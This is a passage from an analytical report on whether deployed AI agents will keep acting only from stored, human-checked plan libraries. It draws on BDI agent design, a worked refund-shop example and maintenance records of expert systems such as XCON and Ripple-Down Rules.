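# Will capability pressure erode hand-verified plan libraries in deployed AI agents?

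## What a hand-verified plan library is and why it might not last

A hand-verified plan library is a set of stored procedures that people have read, tested or proved correct, and from which an AI agent must take all its actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf with a high degree of independence. It might look up an order, change a record, send a message or make a payment. A large language model usually chooses each step as the work proceeds. An agent confined to a plan library instead recognises a situation, finds the procedure that somebody wrote for that situation, and carries it out.

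A hand-verified plan library is attractive because anyone can read it to find out what the agent might do. The drawback is that when the library has no plan for a task, the agent has to stop, even if the model inside it could have worked out an answer. *Capability pressure* is the gain that an operator (the company or agency running the agent) gives up by restricting the agent to the library when a model could do more without that restriction. Models can now write workable plans on the spot, so this pressure already exists, and it is an open question whether the restriction will last.

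### How an agent runs from a library

The exact model of such an agent comes from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition of agent design, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people commit to plans. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) turned the theory into a practical program loop. Beliefs are what the agent currently takes to be true, desires are what it has to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has adopted but not yet finished.

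In *Planning in BDI agents*, Meneguzzi and De Silva (2013) describe the common core of these systems. A plan library is a finite set of plans, each a triple ⟨t, c, b⟩. The trigger t is the event that makes the agent consider the plan. The condition c is a logical formula that the program tests against the agent's beliefs. The body b is a finite sequence of steps, each either an action or a subgoal that other plans in the library can achieve. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), a plan still has an event and a context formula, plus a formula that marks the goal as achieved.

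Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an agent. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents. The shop's library holds five plans.

| Plan | Trigger | Conditions for use | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard return | Customer asks for a refund | Item back in the warehouse; bought within 30 days; price at most $200 | Subgoal: repay the customer. Send a confirmation |
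| Damaged item | Customer asks for a refund | Photo shows damage; bought within 30 days; price at most $200 | Record the damage. Subgoal: repay the customer. Send an apology |
| Large refund | Customer asks for a refund | Price above $200 | Gather the order, payment and messages. Pass the case to a clerk |
| Repay to card | Subgoal "repay the customer" | Shop has the original card on file | Send the money to that card |
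| Repay as credit | Subgoal "repay the customer" | Customer has agreed to store credit | Add the sum to the customer's account |

Programmers often write such plans in AgentSpeak, a language that Rao designed for BDI agents. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form: the goal, then the guard conditions, then the actions in order. The *Damaged item* plan would look roughly like this, with an exclamation mark in front of anything the agent has to achieve:

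```
+!refund(Order) :
    damage_photo(Order) & recent(Order) & small(Order)
    <- record_damage(Order); !repay(Order); send_apology(Order).
```

Now a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken last week. She attaches a photo and ticks a box saying store credit is fine.

1. Her request enters a queue as an event, and the program updates the agent's beliefs with the price, the date and the photo.
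2. The program compares the event with the trigger of every plan. Three plans match. In the vocabulary of *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) these plans are *relevant*.
3. It tests the conditions of the relevant plans against the beliefs. Only *Damaged item* passes, which makes that plan *applicable*.
4. It adds *Damaged item* to the agent's intentions and executes the first step. Had several plans been applicable, it would have picked one.
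5. The second step is a subgoal, so it goes into the queue as a new event and the matching starts again. Both repayment plans are applicable, and the program picks *Repay to card*.
6. The bank rejects the payment. The simplest BDI programs would conclude at this point that the goal is out of reach. Later ones, such as JACK and Jason, try the remaining applicable plans, and the customer gets her store credit.

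In symbols, for an event e and a set of beliefs B, the agent may choose only from

App(e, B) = { ⟨t, c, b⟩ in the library : t matches e, and c follows from B }.

Sometimes that set is empty. Suppose another customer's lamp arrives intact but three weeks late, after the wedding it was meant for. He wants to keep it and get half his money back. The lamp is not in the warehouse, it has no damage, and it cost less than $200, so no plan applies. Meneguzzi and De Silva point out that in a traditional BDI agent, a goal fails once the user-defined plans have run out. *Coverage* is the share of incoming tasks for which the library has a suitable plan. If 90 of every 100 refund requests fit one of the five plans, coverage is 90%, and the shop has to pass the other ten to a clerk or turn them away.

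Real libraries of this kind date back several decades. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand loaded an early BDI program with procedures for handling faults in the space shuttle's thruster system, taken nearly unchanged from the shuttle's operating manuals, and ran it on a simulator they had built. A second copy of the program managed sensors and valves and prompted the astronaut to move the switches. The Sydney air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe had one agent for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft can reach the runway at a given time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the designers gave the agents plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the agents could not choose any others, even though they were physically possible.

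That last feature makes a plan library interesting for safety, though it was not the main reason for having one. Designers of BDI languages chose stored plans because planning from scratch was slow, as Meneguzzi and De Silva explain. But Rao and Georgeff also wanted agents that designers could verify and that would show "all and only the desired behaviours". This report calls the "only" requirement the *safety property*. An agent has it if, before the agent acts on a plan, some reliable check has established that the plan does nothing the operator would forbid.

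This safety property is much narrower than safety as a whole, because it covers which procedures the agent may follow but not whether the agent's beliefs about the world are correct. If the customer faked the photo, the agent will run a sound plan in a situation it wasn't meant for. A plan can also finish without achieving its goal, and two plans running at once can each undo the conditions the other depends on. Meneguzzi and De Silva discuss both problems.

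### Plans, tools, workflows and skills

Several related concepts have similar names, and whether a given agent still works from a hand-verified library often depends on how we define each one.

A *tool* is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as sending money to a card. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for language-model agents, describes tools as atomic, with no decision-making inside. A plan puts tools in an order and states when that order is the right one. The distinction is less clear when a programmer writes a whole procedure as one tool. Suppose the shop's engineers write a function that checks the purchase date, repays the card and sends the confirmation. The agent makes only one call, but a person has fixed every step and condition, so it seems right to count the function as a plan. By contrast, some tools run any database command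 the model writes. Even if someone has approved such a tool, they can't tell from that approval what the agent will do with it.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. By that usage, a system that runs on a plan library is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Workflows and plan libraries differ mostly in structure. A workflow tends to be a single sequence of steps with a few branches, while a library holds many separate plans, each with its own conditions, and provides an alternative when the first plan fails. Anthropic also describes a pattern called routing, in which a classifier sends general questions, refund requests and technical problems to different processes. If each process is fixed, the router and its processes amount to a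 plan library with a crude selection rule.

Another pattern on the same list is harder to classify. The outer code path is fixed, but within it an "orchestrator" model breaks each task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and hands them to other models. The shop could do the same with a sixth plan, *Unusual complaint*: read the messages, let the model decide what to do for the customer, send a reply. A manager has read and approved all three lines, but the middle one only marks where a procedure will go once the customer has written in. The sensible reading is that people have verified the rest of the plan but not that step.

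A *skill* is a reusable package of instructions, and sometimes code, that a language-model agent loads for a kind of task. Its formal definition closely resembles that of a plan. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which it applies, π the policy that produces the actions, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface through which other software calls it. They match C and π to the context conditions and recipes of BDI agents. In use, skills are less like plans because they inform the model without restricting what it does. A skill in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) is a folder with an instruction file. The agent starts with every skill's name and description in its context, reads the full file when the model rates it as relevant, and can run any code in the folder but doesn't have to.

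A skill that consists of one tested script is a plan if the agent can only run the script unaltered and can do nothing outside its skills. It is advice if the model may rewrite the script, skip it, or act with no skill loaded. The surrounding program determines which it is, so a reader can't tell from the skill file alone.

Plan conditions raise a related difficulty. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) covers BDI agents whose developers write the plan library in controlled natural language, while a language model tests whether a plan's conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. People have still checked every plan body, so the library counts as hand-verified. But they approved each plan for certain circumstances, and a model now judges whether those circumstances hold. The refund agent can hardly avoid relying on a model in this way, because it has to interpret the photo.

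The last kind is the *one-off plan*, which a model composes after the task has arrived. This is runtime generation, so nobody has checked the plan beforehand. (Jiang and colleagues call these one-off products simply "plans", but here "plan" alone always means a stored procedure.) A one-off plan is harder to classify if the agent keeps it. In *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016), designers write some of the plans. When no stored plan fits the situation, a planner that reasons with probabilities generates a new one, which the agent executes and stores for reuse. The library then contains both the designers' plans and generated plans that no person has reviewed.

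### Five forms of erosion

*Erosion* is any change that leads an agent to act on plans that no person has checked. These changes differ greatly in how much they matter. Some remove the safety property, while others may keep it by replacing the human check with another reliable check of each plan before use.

The simplest form of erosion leaves the library unchanged but lets the model compose a plan whenever no existing plan applies. Researchers built this kind of fallback long before language models could do it. Propice-plan, which Despouys and Ingrand published in 1999 and Meneguzzi and De Silva describe in detail, adds a planning module to a BDI agent. When the agent finds no usable plan, the module builds one from existing plans, which the designer has annotated with their expected effects. A language model in the shop wouldn't be limited to existing plans unless somebody imposed that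 limit. The fallback removes the safety property only for tasks the library doesn't cover, but those are the tasks nobody thought through in advance.

Open-ended steps inside approved plans are less visible. Every plan in the library is still marked as approved, and the number of approved plans may even rise, while more and more of them contain a step like the one in *Unusual complaint*. *Generalised BDI Planning* (Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren, 2025) leaves steps open by design, using plan sketches in which the designer fixes some operations and the planner fills in the others. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* similarly suggests that the step-by-step instructions in skills may in time give way to a description of the desired result. The safety property fails within an open-ended step, and how badly depends on what the model can access there. A step that only lets the model word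 an apology puts little at risk, but the same step with access to the payment tool is effectively a fallback.

In a third form, people keep approving plans but stop checking them. The shop's manager might receive forty new plans on a Friday afternoon and sign them all off in ten minutes. Anthropic advises anyone who installs a skill from a less-trusted source to audit it thoroughly, starting with its files, but a user who just clicks "install" has approved the skill without checking it. The safety that checking provided is gone, but the records still show human approval, so this form is probably the hardest to detect from outside.

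Machines may also come to write the entries or check them. OpenAI suggests that developers use advanced models to turn help-centre documents into instructions for an agent. If a clerk then reads and tests every instruction, the library is still hand-verified, because the definition depends on who checked the plans, not who wrote them. If machines do the checking, it no longer is, and tools for this already exist. Anthropic's skill-creator runs tests with several agents in parallel and has other agents compare two versions of a skill without knowing which is which. Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Whether the safety property survives depends on the checker. A program that proves that no plan can ever refund more than the customer spent is more reliable on that point than a tired manager. A second model's approval is less reliable, though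 it is hard to say by how much. *Checked generation* moves machine checking to run time. A model writes the plan after the task arrives, and a program tests it against fixed rules before or during execution. Combined with a fallback, this could restore some of what the fallback gives up.

In the last form, outright replacement, the operator retires the library and the agent plans everything. Meneguzzi and colleagues have built a BDI agent like this, GePetto, in which a planner replaces the plan library. They call it a radical departure from existing designs, and Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, confirm that most BDI systems still rely on plans fixed in advance. Agiollo and Omicini worry about a trend they call eliminativism, in which developers who have a capable model stop using beliefs, intentions and the rest of the structure.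 Replacement can also happen one entry at a time. Anthropic expects that skills which teach a model something it cannot do reliably may become unnecessary as models improve, and suggests testing the model without the skill. If the model passes, the skill is no longer needed. Anthropic expects skills that record a team's own way of working to last longer. Full replacement removes hand verification, and it also removes the safety property unless the operator replaces the library with checked generation.

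### The argument for erosion

The case for expecting some or all of this rests on six premises, and people would disagree about each one.

1. Upkeep grows costly. *Upkeep* is the yearly work of changing, adding and rechecking entries so that a library stays correct. OpenAI points developers towards agents where rulesets have become so intricate that updates are expensive or error-prone, and Meneguzzi and colleagues complain of the "heavy knowledge engineering burden" that plan rules place on a designer. Rao and Georgeff took the opposite view of BDI plans. They held that a new plan requires no change to the old ones, and reported that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulation, the time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

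2. Hand checking falls behind. Plans call other plans, so a library can produce more courses of action than it has entries. Two of the shop's plans lead to repayment and each can end in either of two ways, which already makes four combinations. The premise is that this number grows faster than the hours people have for checking.

3. Libraries fail at the edge, where demand remains. *Brittleness* is a sharp drop in performance, often without warning, on cases at or beyond the edge of the stored knowledge. The man with the late lamp still wants half his money back, whatever the library contains.

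4. Operators have abandoned such libraries before. The precedent is the expert system, a kind of program that reasoned from a *rule base*, a store of if-then rules that people wrote down in advance.

5. Generation is now the cheaper way to serve the demand at the edge. A person who writes, tests and approves a new plan for late wedding presents may need days, and may never see a second case. A model can compose a plan while the customer waits. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* presents this as the main thing a model contributes: the agent can choose and adapt its path where older software would "simply execute set rules".

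6. Nothing else holds the restriction in place. If designers adopted plan libraries because planning was slow, that reason is disappearing, and Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that planning algorithms are now practical enough to take over. Caution may be temporary too. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The premise is that no law, liability or customer demand will supply a more lasting reason.

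Not every form of erosion requires all six premises. Approval without real checking requires little beyond the premise that checking falls behind, and it could happen in an organization that never lets a model write anything. A fallback requires that the library fail at the edge of its coverage and that generation be cheap there, but the library's upkeep could still be affordable. Outright replacement requires much more, because the operator would also have to give up plans that work well on covered tasks, and cheap generation at the edge is no reason to do that. The history of abandoned rule bases is evidence about how operators behave under this kind of pressure, and the pressure could be real even if that history turned out to be a poor guide. Only the last premise is necessary for every form, because a regulator that insisted on approved procedures and inspected how people checked them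 could keep an operator on its library even if the other five premises were true.

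## What expert-system rule bases cost to keep correct

Companies and hospitals ran expert systems for years, and some of the people who maintained their hand-written rules published figures. We can use this record to test the premise that upkeep becomes too burdensome as a library grows. Expert systems handled problems that normally needed a specialist. A general-purpose program, the interpreter, compared the if-then rules with the facts of a case and ran one that matched. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) remark in *Expert Systems* that these programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. A rule is smaller than a plan, with a condition and usually one short action, but keeping it correct involves the same work. Somebody has to notice that an entry is wrong or missing, fix or add it, and check that the others still work.

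Suppose a library has n entries. In a year people change a share r of them and add another a, and each change takes h hours, including rechecking. Then

yearly upkeep in hours = (r·n + a) · h.

If r and h stay constant, upkeep grows in proportion to the library. An operator can usually accept this, since a larger library presumably does more work. Upkeep becomes a much greater threat if h rises with n, because every new entry then makes all later changes slower.

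### R1/XCON at Digital

The best-documented rule base belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation, which let customers assemble their own computers from a long list of options. Almost every order was unique. Technical editors had to spot missing or incompatible parts and draw diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components went. Digital had tried to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978 with a rule-based program called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

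One of its rules was roughly this: if the current job is to fit modules into a box, the chosen module connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check for panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 such steps.

McDermott gives the size of the rule base up to 1980. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives the count for about 1984, and Bobrow and colleagues give the count for 1986. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last count.

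| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration version for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had spent five months correcting its output |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer rule language, OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handled every VAX-11 model made in the US |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also handled the more complicated PDP-11 family |
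| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed each year |

The last jump looks too steep for a single year, so the 1986 count was probably out of date when it appeared.

Much of the growth came from giving the program more to do. Bobrow and colleagues report that, of the rules Digital added to the first version, about 35% covered new types of computer and 15% extended the task itself, for example to laying out cables. The other half refined the program's existing knowledge. McDermott was surprised in 1979 to find that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

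Testing before release had not revealed how much was missing. In late 1979, six experts reviewed R1's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at Digital then expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. Between May and December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. If the split were exactly even, wrong or missing rules would account for problems in about 16% of orders. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

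Digital set up a 12-person group to look after the program. Besides the manager, three people collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on fitting the program into the company's routines. When a configuration looked wrong, a plant supervisor filled in a form, an engineer worked out whether it was wrong and why, and a third person made the repair. Each rule-writer needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. According to Polit, Digital later put its trainees through a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

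Bobrow and colleagues report that expanding the rule base from about 700 rules to 3,500 took over 50 person-years. That is about 56 added rules per person-year, or four to five working days per rule. Writing a single rule took less time than this, since the effort presumably also covered rules that were rewritten or discarded, component data, and a faster version of the rule language. By 1987, about 3,100 rules changed each year. At the earlier pace, those changes would have occupied about 55 people full time, though changing an old rule is probably quicker than developing a new one.

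Digital could afford the upkeep. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short summary of the system, reports savings of $25 million a year and says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98% accuracy. Any such savings estimate depends on a guess about what the same orders would have cost without the program. But even 55 people at $100,000 a year each would have cost less than a quarter of that amount, and Bobrow and colleagues judged the upkeep expensive but well worth paying for.

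Soloway and colleagues describe a rule base that performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change, a trend that worried Digital. A maintenance group would see the same trend if h were rising. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the situation a "nightmare". Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to write XCON's successor in it. Digital was still writing the successor when Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain, so their paper is better evidence about the old problem than about whether RIME solved it.

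*Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, written by members of Digital's team in 1989, reviews a decade of building such systems. The record shows that the company responded to rising upkeep by reorganising its rules and training more people to write them. XCON's eventual retirement is poorly documented, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a case of a rule base abandoned because of upkeep.

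### Why adding a rule can change old results

Early on, R1 seemed easy to extend. In 1980 the assembly plants asked for R1 to configure incomplete orders without filling in the missing parts, and to follow special guidelines for customers who bought many near-identical systems. Nobody had planned for either ability, but McDermott's group added both with almost no change to the existing rules. This resembles Rao and Georgeff's claim that adding a BDI plan leaves existing plans unchanged.

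In *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, Compton, Ramadan and colleagues grant that it is very easy to add a rule to an expert system. But they report that new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system", including in ways their author hadn't intended.

This can happen when several rules match the same situation. R1's interpreter preferred the most specific one, so a new rule with one extra condition would take over from an older rule wherever that condition held, including in cases the older rule had handled correctly. R1's rules also affected each other through the shared working memory they read from and wrote to. If a new rule recorded that a module was already in place, different rules would match at the next step, and the difference could carry on through the several hundred remaining steps, which nobody could discover by reading the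 new rule alone.

Plans also interact. Suppose the manager of the refund shop adds *Repay by gift card*, a plan for the subgoal "repay the customer" that applies when the order was a present. She intends it for unwanted wedding gifts returned unopened. But *Damaged item* uses the same subgoal, so a customer whose gift arrived broken may now receive a gift card instead of money, even though nobody edited *Damaged item*.

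A rule is even harder to change when nobody knows what it is for. Yen and colleagues list this among the major difficulties with large rule bases, because the rules don't include their purpose. Compton and colleagues give an example from MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis. Its interpreter checked each rule's conditions in sequence, so the developers put the most important ones first to make the program ask the doctor about those first. Nothing in the rule base recorded this. A later maintainer who sorted the conditions alphabetically would have preserved the logic but made the program ask its questions in a worse order.

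Piecemeal additions make the problem worse. McDermott thought that programs like R1 had to grow bit by bit, since experts only notice missing knowledge when they see a mistake, but that this was likely to make the rule base convoluted and hard to understand. When his group rewrote R1 in 1980, they cut it from 750 rules to 500 while making it more capable. They eliminated about 150 of the old rules by merging duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying strategies. The rewrite took four person-months. McDermott predicted that R1 would need further rewrites, as RIME later confirmed. Operators of large plan libraries should probably budget for occasional rewrites too.

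A more restrictive language can also reduce the work each change takes. The maintainers of PROSE, AT&T's program for configuring telephone equipment, faced much the same problem as XCON's. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that some AT&T products changed at nearly the rate Digital had seen, 40 to 50% a year. They considered timing the real difficulty, because the maintainers had no say over when a product changed, and a configurator that couldn't handle the new features was of little use to the people selling them.

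PROSE's builders kept nearly all product knowledge in one place, as descriptions of valid configurations rather than instructions for assembling them. For example, a shelf of equipment might have seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so its description limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. Partly because the language, C-Classic, had no general "or" and no negation, its built-in checker could find contradictions in the knowledge base in reasonable time. The checker caught many errors before anyone ran the program. Product experts could also follow the descriptions with a little help, so ordinary code inspections checked the product facts as well as the code.

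These are the builders' own impressions, formed while the system was still spreading through the company. They suggest that part of XCON's trouble came from its notation and could have been avoided. Neither team could avoid the product changes or do much about r.

### Attaching a correction to the mistake

Rule bases can need constant revision even when their subject does not change. GARVAN-ES1 added clinical comments to thyroid test reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, to help general practitioners decide what to do for a patient. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) notes that it was among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that its staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. The thyroid gland did not change in those years, but a report by Compton from the period, cited in *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999),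 describes a system that always needed one more significant and essential change.

Compton concluded that the trouble came from how experts respond when asked for a rule. In his view, as Richards describes it, they justify their conclusion for the case in front of them and never really explain how they reached it. A pathologist asked why a result suggests one disorder will mention whatever separates it from the alternatives that come to mind. That answer is too broad as a general rule, and later patients will reveal exceptions. McDermott had met the same problem at Digital, where experts insisted that all the relevant knowledge about two subtasks had been supplied and turned out to be wrong.

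If experts give reasons that hold only in context, the program can store the context with the reason. Compton and others developed *Ripple-Down Rules* from this idea, out of frustration with GARVAN-ES1. Each correction becomes an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the interpreter checks the exception only after that rule has fired.

Richards explains the method with animals. The rule base starts with a default that draws no conclusion. An expert sees a frog and adds a rule that croaking animals are frogs. She sees a leopard and adds a rule for black spots, which the interpreter tries only on animals that don't croak. Then a toad arrives, which croaks and has black spots and short back legs. The program outputs "frog". The expert enters "toad" and has to pick a feature that distinguishes this animal from the frog that prompted the first rule. She might pick the short back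 legs. The rule base now looks like this:

```
default: no conclusion
  if it croaks: frog                    (stored case: the frog)
      except if back legs short: toad   (stored case: the toad)
  otherwise, if black spots: leopard    (stored case: the leopard)
```

The stored cases are called *cornerstone cases*, and the software tests each new rule against them. It rejects any rule that would change the answer for a stored case the experts have already settled. The expert never edits or deletes an old rule.

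In an ordinary rule base, a new rule can change the result for any input that satisfies its condition, and the facts it leaves behind can change results for other inputs too. A Ripple-Down Rule can change results only for inputs that satisfy its condition and follow the same path through the rule base as the case being corrected. An animal with short back legs that doesn't croak never reaches the toad rule, so that rule cannot change its result.

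Blood tests often call for several comments at once, so a later version of the method follows every branch that matches. This means more of the stored cases can reach a new rule. The software shows the expert a stored case that the draft rule would wrongly capture, and she adds a condition to exclude it. This repeats until no such case remains. Compton and colleagues found that even when up to 600 stored cases could reach a rule, the expert had to look at only two or three before the rule was precise enough.

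The method has two drawbacks. Knowledge on one branch isn't available on another, so experts may have to enter the same thing twice, though Compton and colleagues say this happened less in practice than people feared. The check is also a good regression test, but it covers only stored cases, so it can't prove that a rule does no harm. If the program had correctly labelled a hundred short-legged frogs and nobody had stored any, the toad rule would relabel them all without a warning.

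### Sixteen thousand rules in one pathology service

The first system of this kind in routine use was PEIRS, which interpreted pathology results. After the initial set-up, an expert built it without programming support while the laboratory was using it. According to Compton and colleagues, he added about 2,400 rules at around three minutes each, or about 120 hours in all. PEIRS ran for four years and covered about a quarter of chemical pathology.

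Compton, Peters and colleagues published much larger usage figures from a commercial successor in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006). Over 29 months, pathologists added more than 16,000 rules, and the software interpreted 6 million cases. Adding a rule took 77 seconds on average, which comes to about 340 hours in total, or 12 hours a month for some 550 new rules. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the software's reports.

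The paper also bears directly on whether h rises with n. In one rule base, which reached 9,307 rules, the time per rule increased roughly with the logarithm of the size:

h(n) ≈ α + β · log n,

where α and β are constants. Growing from 1,000 to 2,000 rules then adds as many seconds to each new rule as growing from 4,000 to 8,000. If an author had to compare each new rule with every existing one, h would rise in proportion to n, and building a base of 9,307 rules would take about 43 million comparisons. So the time per change did go up, as the premise requires, but far too slowly to make the rule base unaffordable.

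These figures call for caution, partly because the authors had a financial interest in the software. The 77 seconds presumably exclude any thinking a pathologist did before starting on the rule, whereas Digital's 50 person-years included nearly everything, so dividing one figure by the other would give a misleadingly flattering ratio.

The editing rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the laboratory was soon sending out over 80% of its reports unchecked, and pathologists couldn't edit reports they didn't read. If they read only a fifth of the reports and edited 1.5% of the total, they changed about 7.5% of those they read. The true error rate could be higher or lower than that, since they had probably stopped checking the comments they trusted most. Their decision to stop suggests confidence, but it also made errors in the unchecked reports less likely to be found and lead to a new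 rule.

*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) again used logs from the same company, Pacific Knowledge Systems. Experts were still adding rules after years of use, and could do so very quickly whatever the size or age of the rule base. This isn't independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that the first 29 months were unusually easy. It also supports half of the premise, since the work never finished even with a method designed to keep maintenance light. The pathologists could carry on because each task was small.

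### Which features make upkeep expensive

The number of rules alone is a poor predictor of maintenance trouble, since the pathologists' 16,000 rules caused less of it than XCON's 6,200. The two systems also differed in how fast their subject matter changed, how much one rule could affect others, and who edited the rules. Because all three differed at once, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

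Operators can do least about the rate of change. A refund policy may stay the same for a year, but an agent that books travel through other companies' websites would need new plans whenever one of those companies redesigned a page. Its operator would learn of the redesign from the agent's failures. Wright and colleagues' complaint about timing would apply fully to such an agent.

Interaction depends much more on design. Ripple-Down Rules confine each correction to one path, and PROSE used a somewhat less expressive language so that a program could look for contradictions. Designers of plan libraries could copy both ideas. They might, for example, let a new repayment plan apply only when a named parent plan calls it. The drawback would be repetition, since the shop would need separate entries for returns and for damaged goods.

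Who edits the rules may matter as much as either. At Digital, a fault went from a plant supervisor to an engineer and then to a programmer with months of training. In the laboratory, the pathologist who noticed a poor comment corrected it herself, with the case still on the screen. The shop's upkeep may look like the laboratory's if the refund clerk who receives its failed cases can add a plan directly, but it will look more like Digital's if she has to file a request with an engineering team, even if the notation is well designed.

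A blood-test comment is much simpler than an action, though. It has no side effects inside the laboratory, and a doctor reads it before anything happens to the patient. The expert can usually tell from the case alone whether the comment is right. Rerunning a stored case takes an instant and gives an exact answer. To rerun a stored refund, the shop would need a simulated bank that rejects the payment as the real one did, and the rerun might still miss a fault that appears only when two plans run at once.

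XCON is closer to an acting agent in that it built each configuration step by step, and every step changed the situation for the next. It was also the harder of the two systems to maintain. The sequence of steps may have contributed to that, but Digital's fast-changing products might explain the difference on their own.

Compton and colleagues tested whether their method worked beyond classification by using it to choose the components and conditions for ion chromatography, a technique chemists use to separate charged substances in a sample. This is a configuration task, for which most researchers in the field would have used a more elaborate search procedure. The results were surprisingly good, apparently because experts had added each piece of knowledge exactly where the simple procedure fell short. But the team had a database of some 4,000 known methods and the help of one of the world's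 leading specialists, and the output was still advice to a chemist. Richards lists extensions to planning and robot football, and notes that a rule's conclusion can be an action. None of these has a usage record comparable to the pathology data.

The pathology evidence probably applies best to one part of a plan, its conditions for use. Deciding which plan suits a refund request is a classification task, and a clerk could correct a wrong choice in a minute or two by adding an exception and checking it against past requests. Correcting the plan body is harder. For the man whose lamp arrived after the wedding, the clerk can quickly record that late gifts deserve a partial refund, but somebody still has to write the steps that refund half the price while the customer keeps the item, and check how those steps affect a stock system built on the assumption that refunded items come back.

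## How much of a plan library people can check

If somebody does write the partial-refund plan for late gifts, a colleague can read it in a few minutes and confirm that it does what the shop intends. The time it takes to read plans one at a time grows in proportion to the size of the library. The premise that hand checking falls behind is about what plans do in combination.

Even the refund shop's five plans contain a fault that someone reading them one at a time would probably miss. A customer sends back a broken $60 lamp and attaches a photo, so *Damaged item* and *Standard return* both apply. The agent picks *Damaged item*, records the damage and refunds her card. Then the mail server goes down, and the apology email can't be sent. A failed step makes the whole plan fail, so the agent tries the other applicable plan, *Standard return*, and refunds her a second time.

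### Paths through a goal-plan tree

How fast such combinations multiply can be calculated exactly, at least for an idealised library. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) represents the agent's options as a tree. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into the subgoals it needs. The agent has to complete only one plan for a goal, but it has to achieve every subgoal of that plan. A path is one complete run through the tree, from the first action to the last.

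Suppose every goal has j applicable plans, every plan above the bottom layer has k subgoals, and the tree has d layers of goals. Assume for now that no action ever fails. Let G(d) be the number of successful paths for a goal with d layers. A plan in the bottom layer has no subgoals and can succeed in only one way, so G(1) = j. Higher up, a plan must achieve k subgoals in turn, each in G(d−1) ways, which makes G(d−1)^k ways for the plan. The goal has j such plans to choose from, so

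G(d) = j · G(d−1)^k.

Working upwards, G(2) = j · j^k = j^(k+1), and G(3) = j · (j^(k+1))^k = j^(k²+k+1). In general, for k greater than 1,

G(d) = j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1)) = j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)).

With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, a tree of depth 3 has 42 plan nodes and 2^7 = 128 successful paths. A tree of depth 4 has 170 plan nodes, about four times as many, and 2^15 = 32,768 successful paths, 256 times as many. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to read a plan and one minute to test a path, going from depth 3 to depth 4 increases the reading time from about 10 hours to 42 and the testing time from about two hours to 546, or nearly 14 working weeks. A tree of depth 5 would have 682 plan nodes and over two billion successful paths.

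A plan node is one place where a plan can be used, and the same plan can be used in several places, so a library may have far fewer plans than its tree has nodes. For example, *Repay to card* sits under both *Standard return* and *Damaged item*. A small library can therefore produce many combinations. In the extreme case, where every plan in a layer calls the same subgoal twice, a library of eight plans, two for each of four layers, produces all 32,768 paths.

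### What failure handling adds

The count becomes much larger once actions can fail, because the agent then retries a failed goal with each applicable plan it has left. For example, without retries, the shop's repayment subgoal can succeed in two ways, by card or by credit. With retries, it can succeed in four ways: by card, by credit, by card after credit has failed, or by credit after card has failed. It can also fail in two ways, one for each order of trying the two plans.

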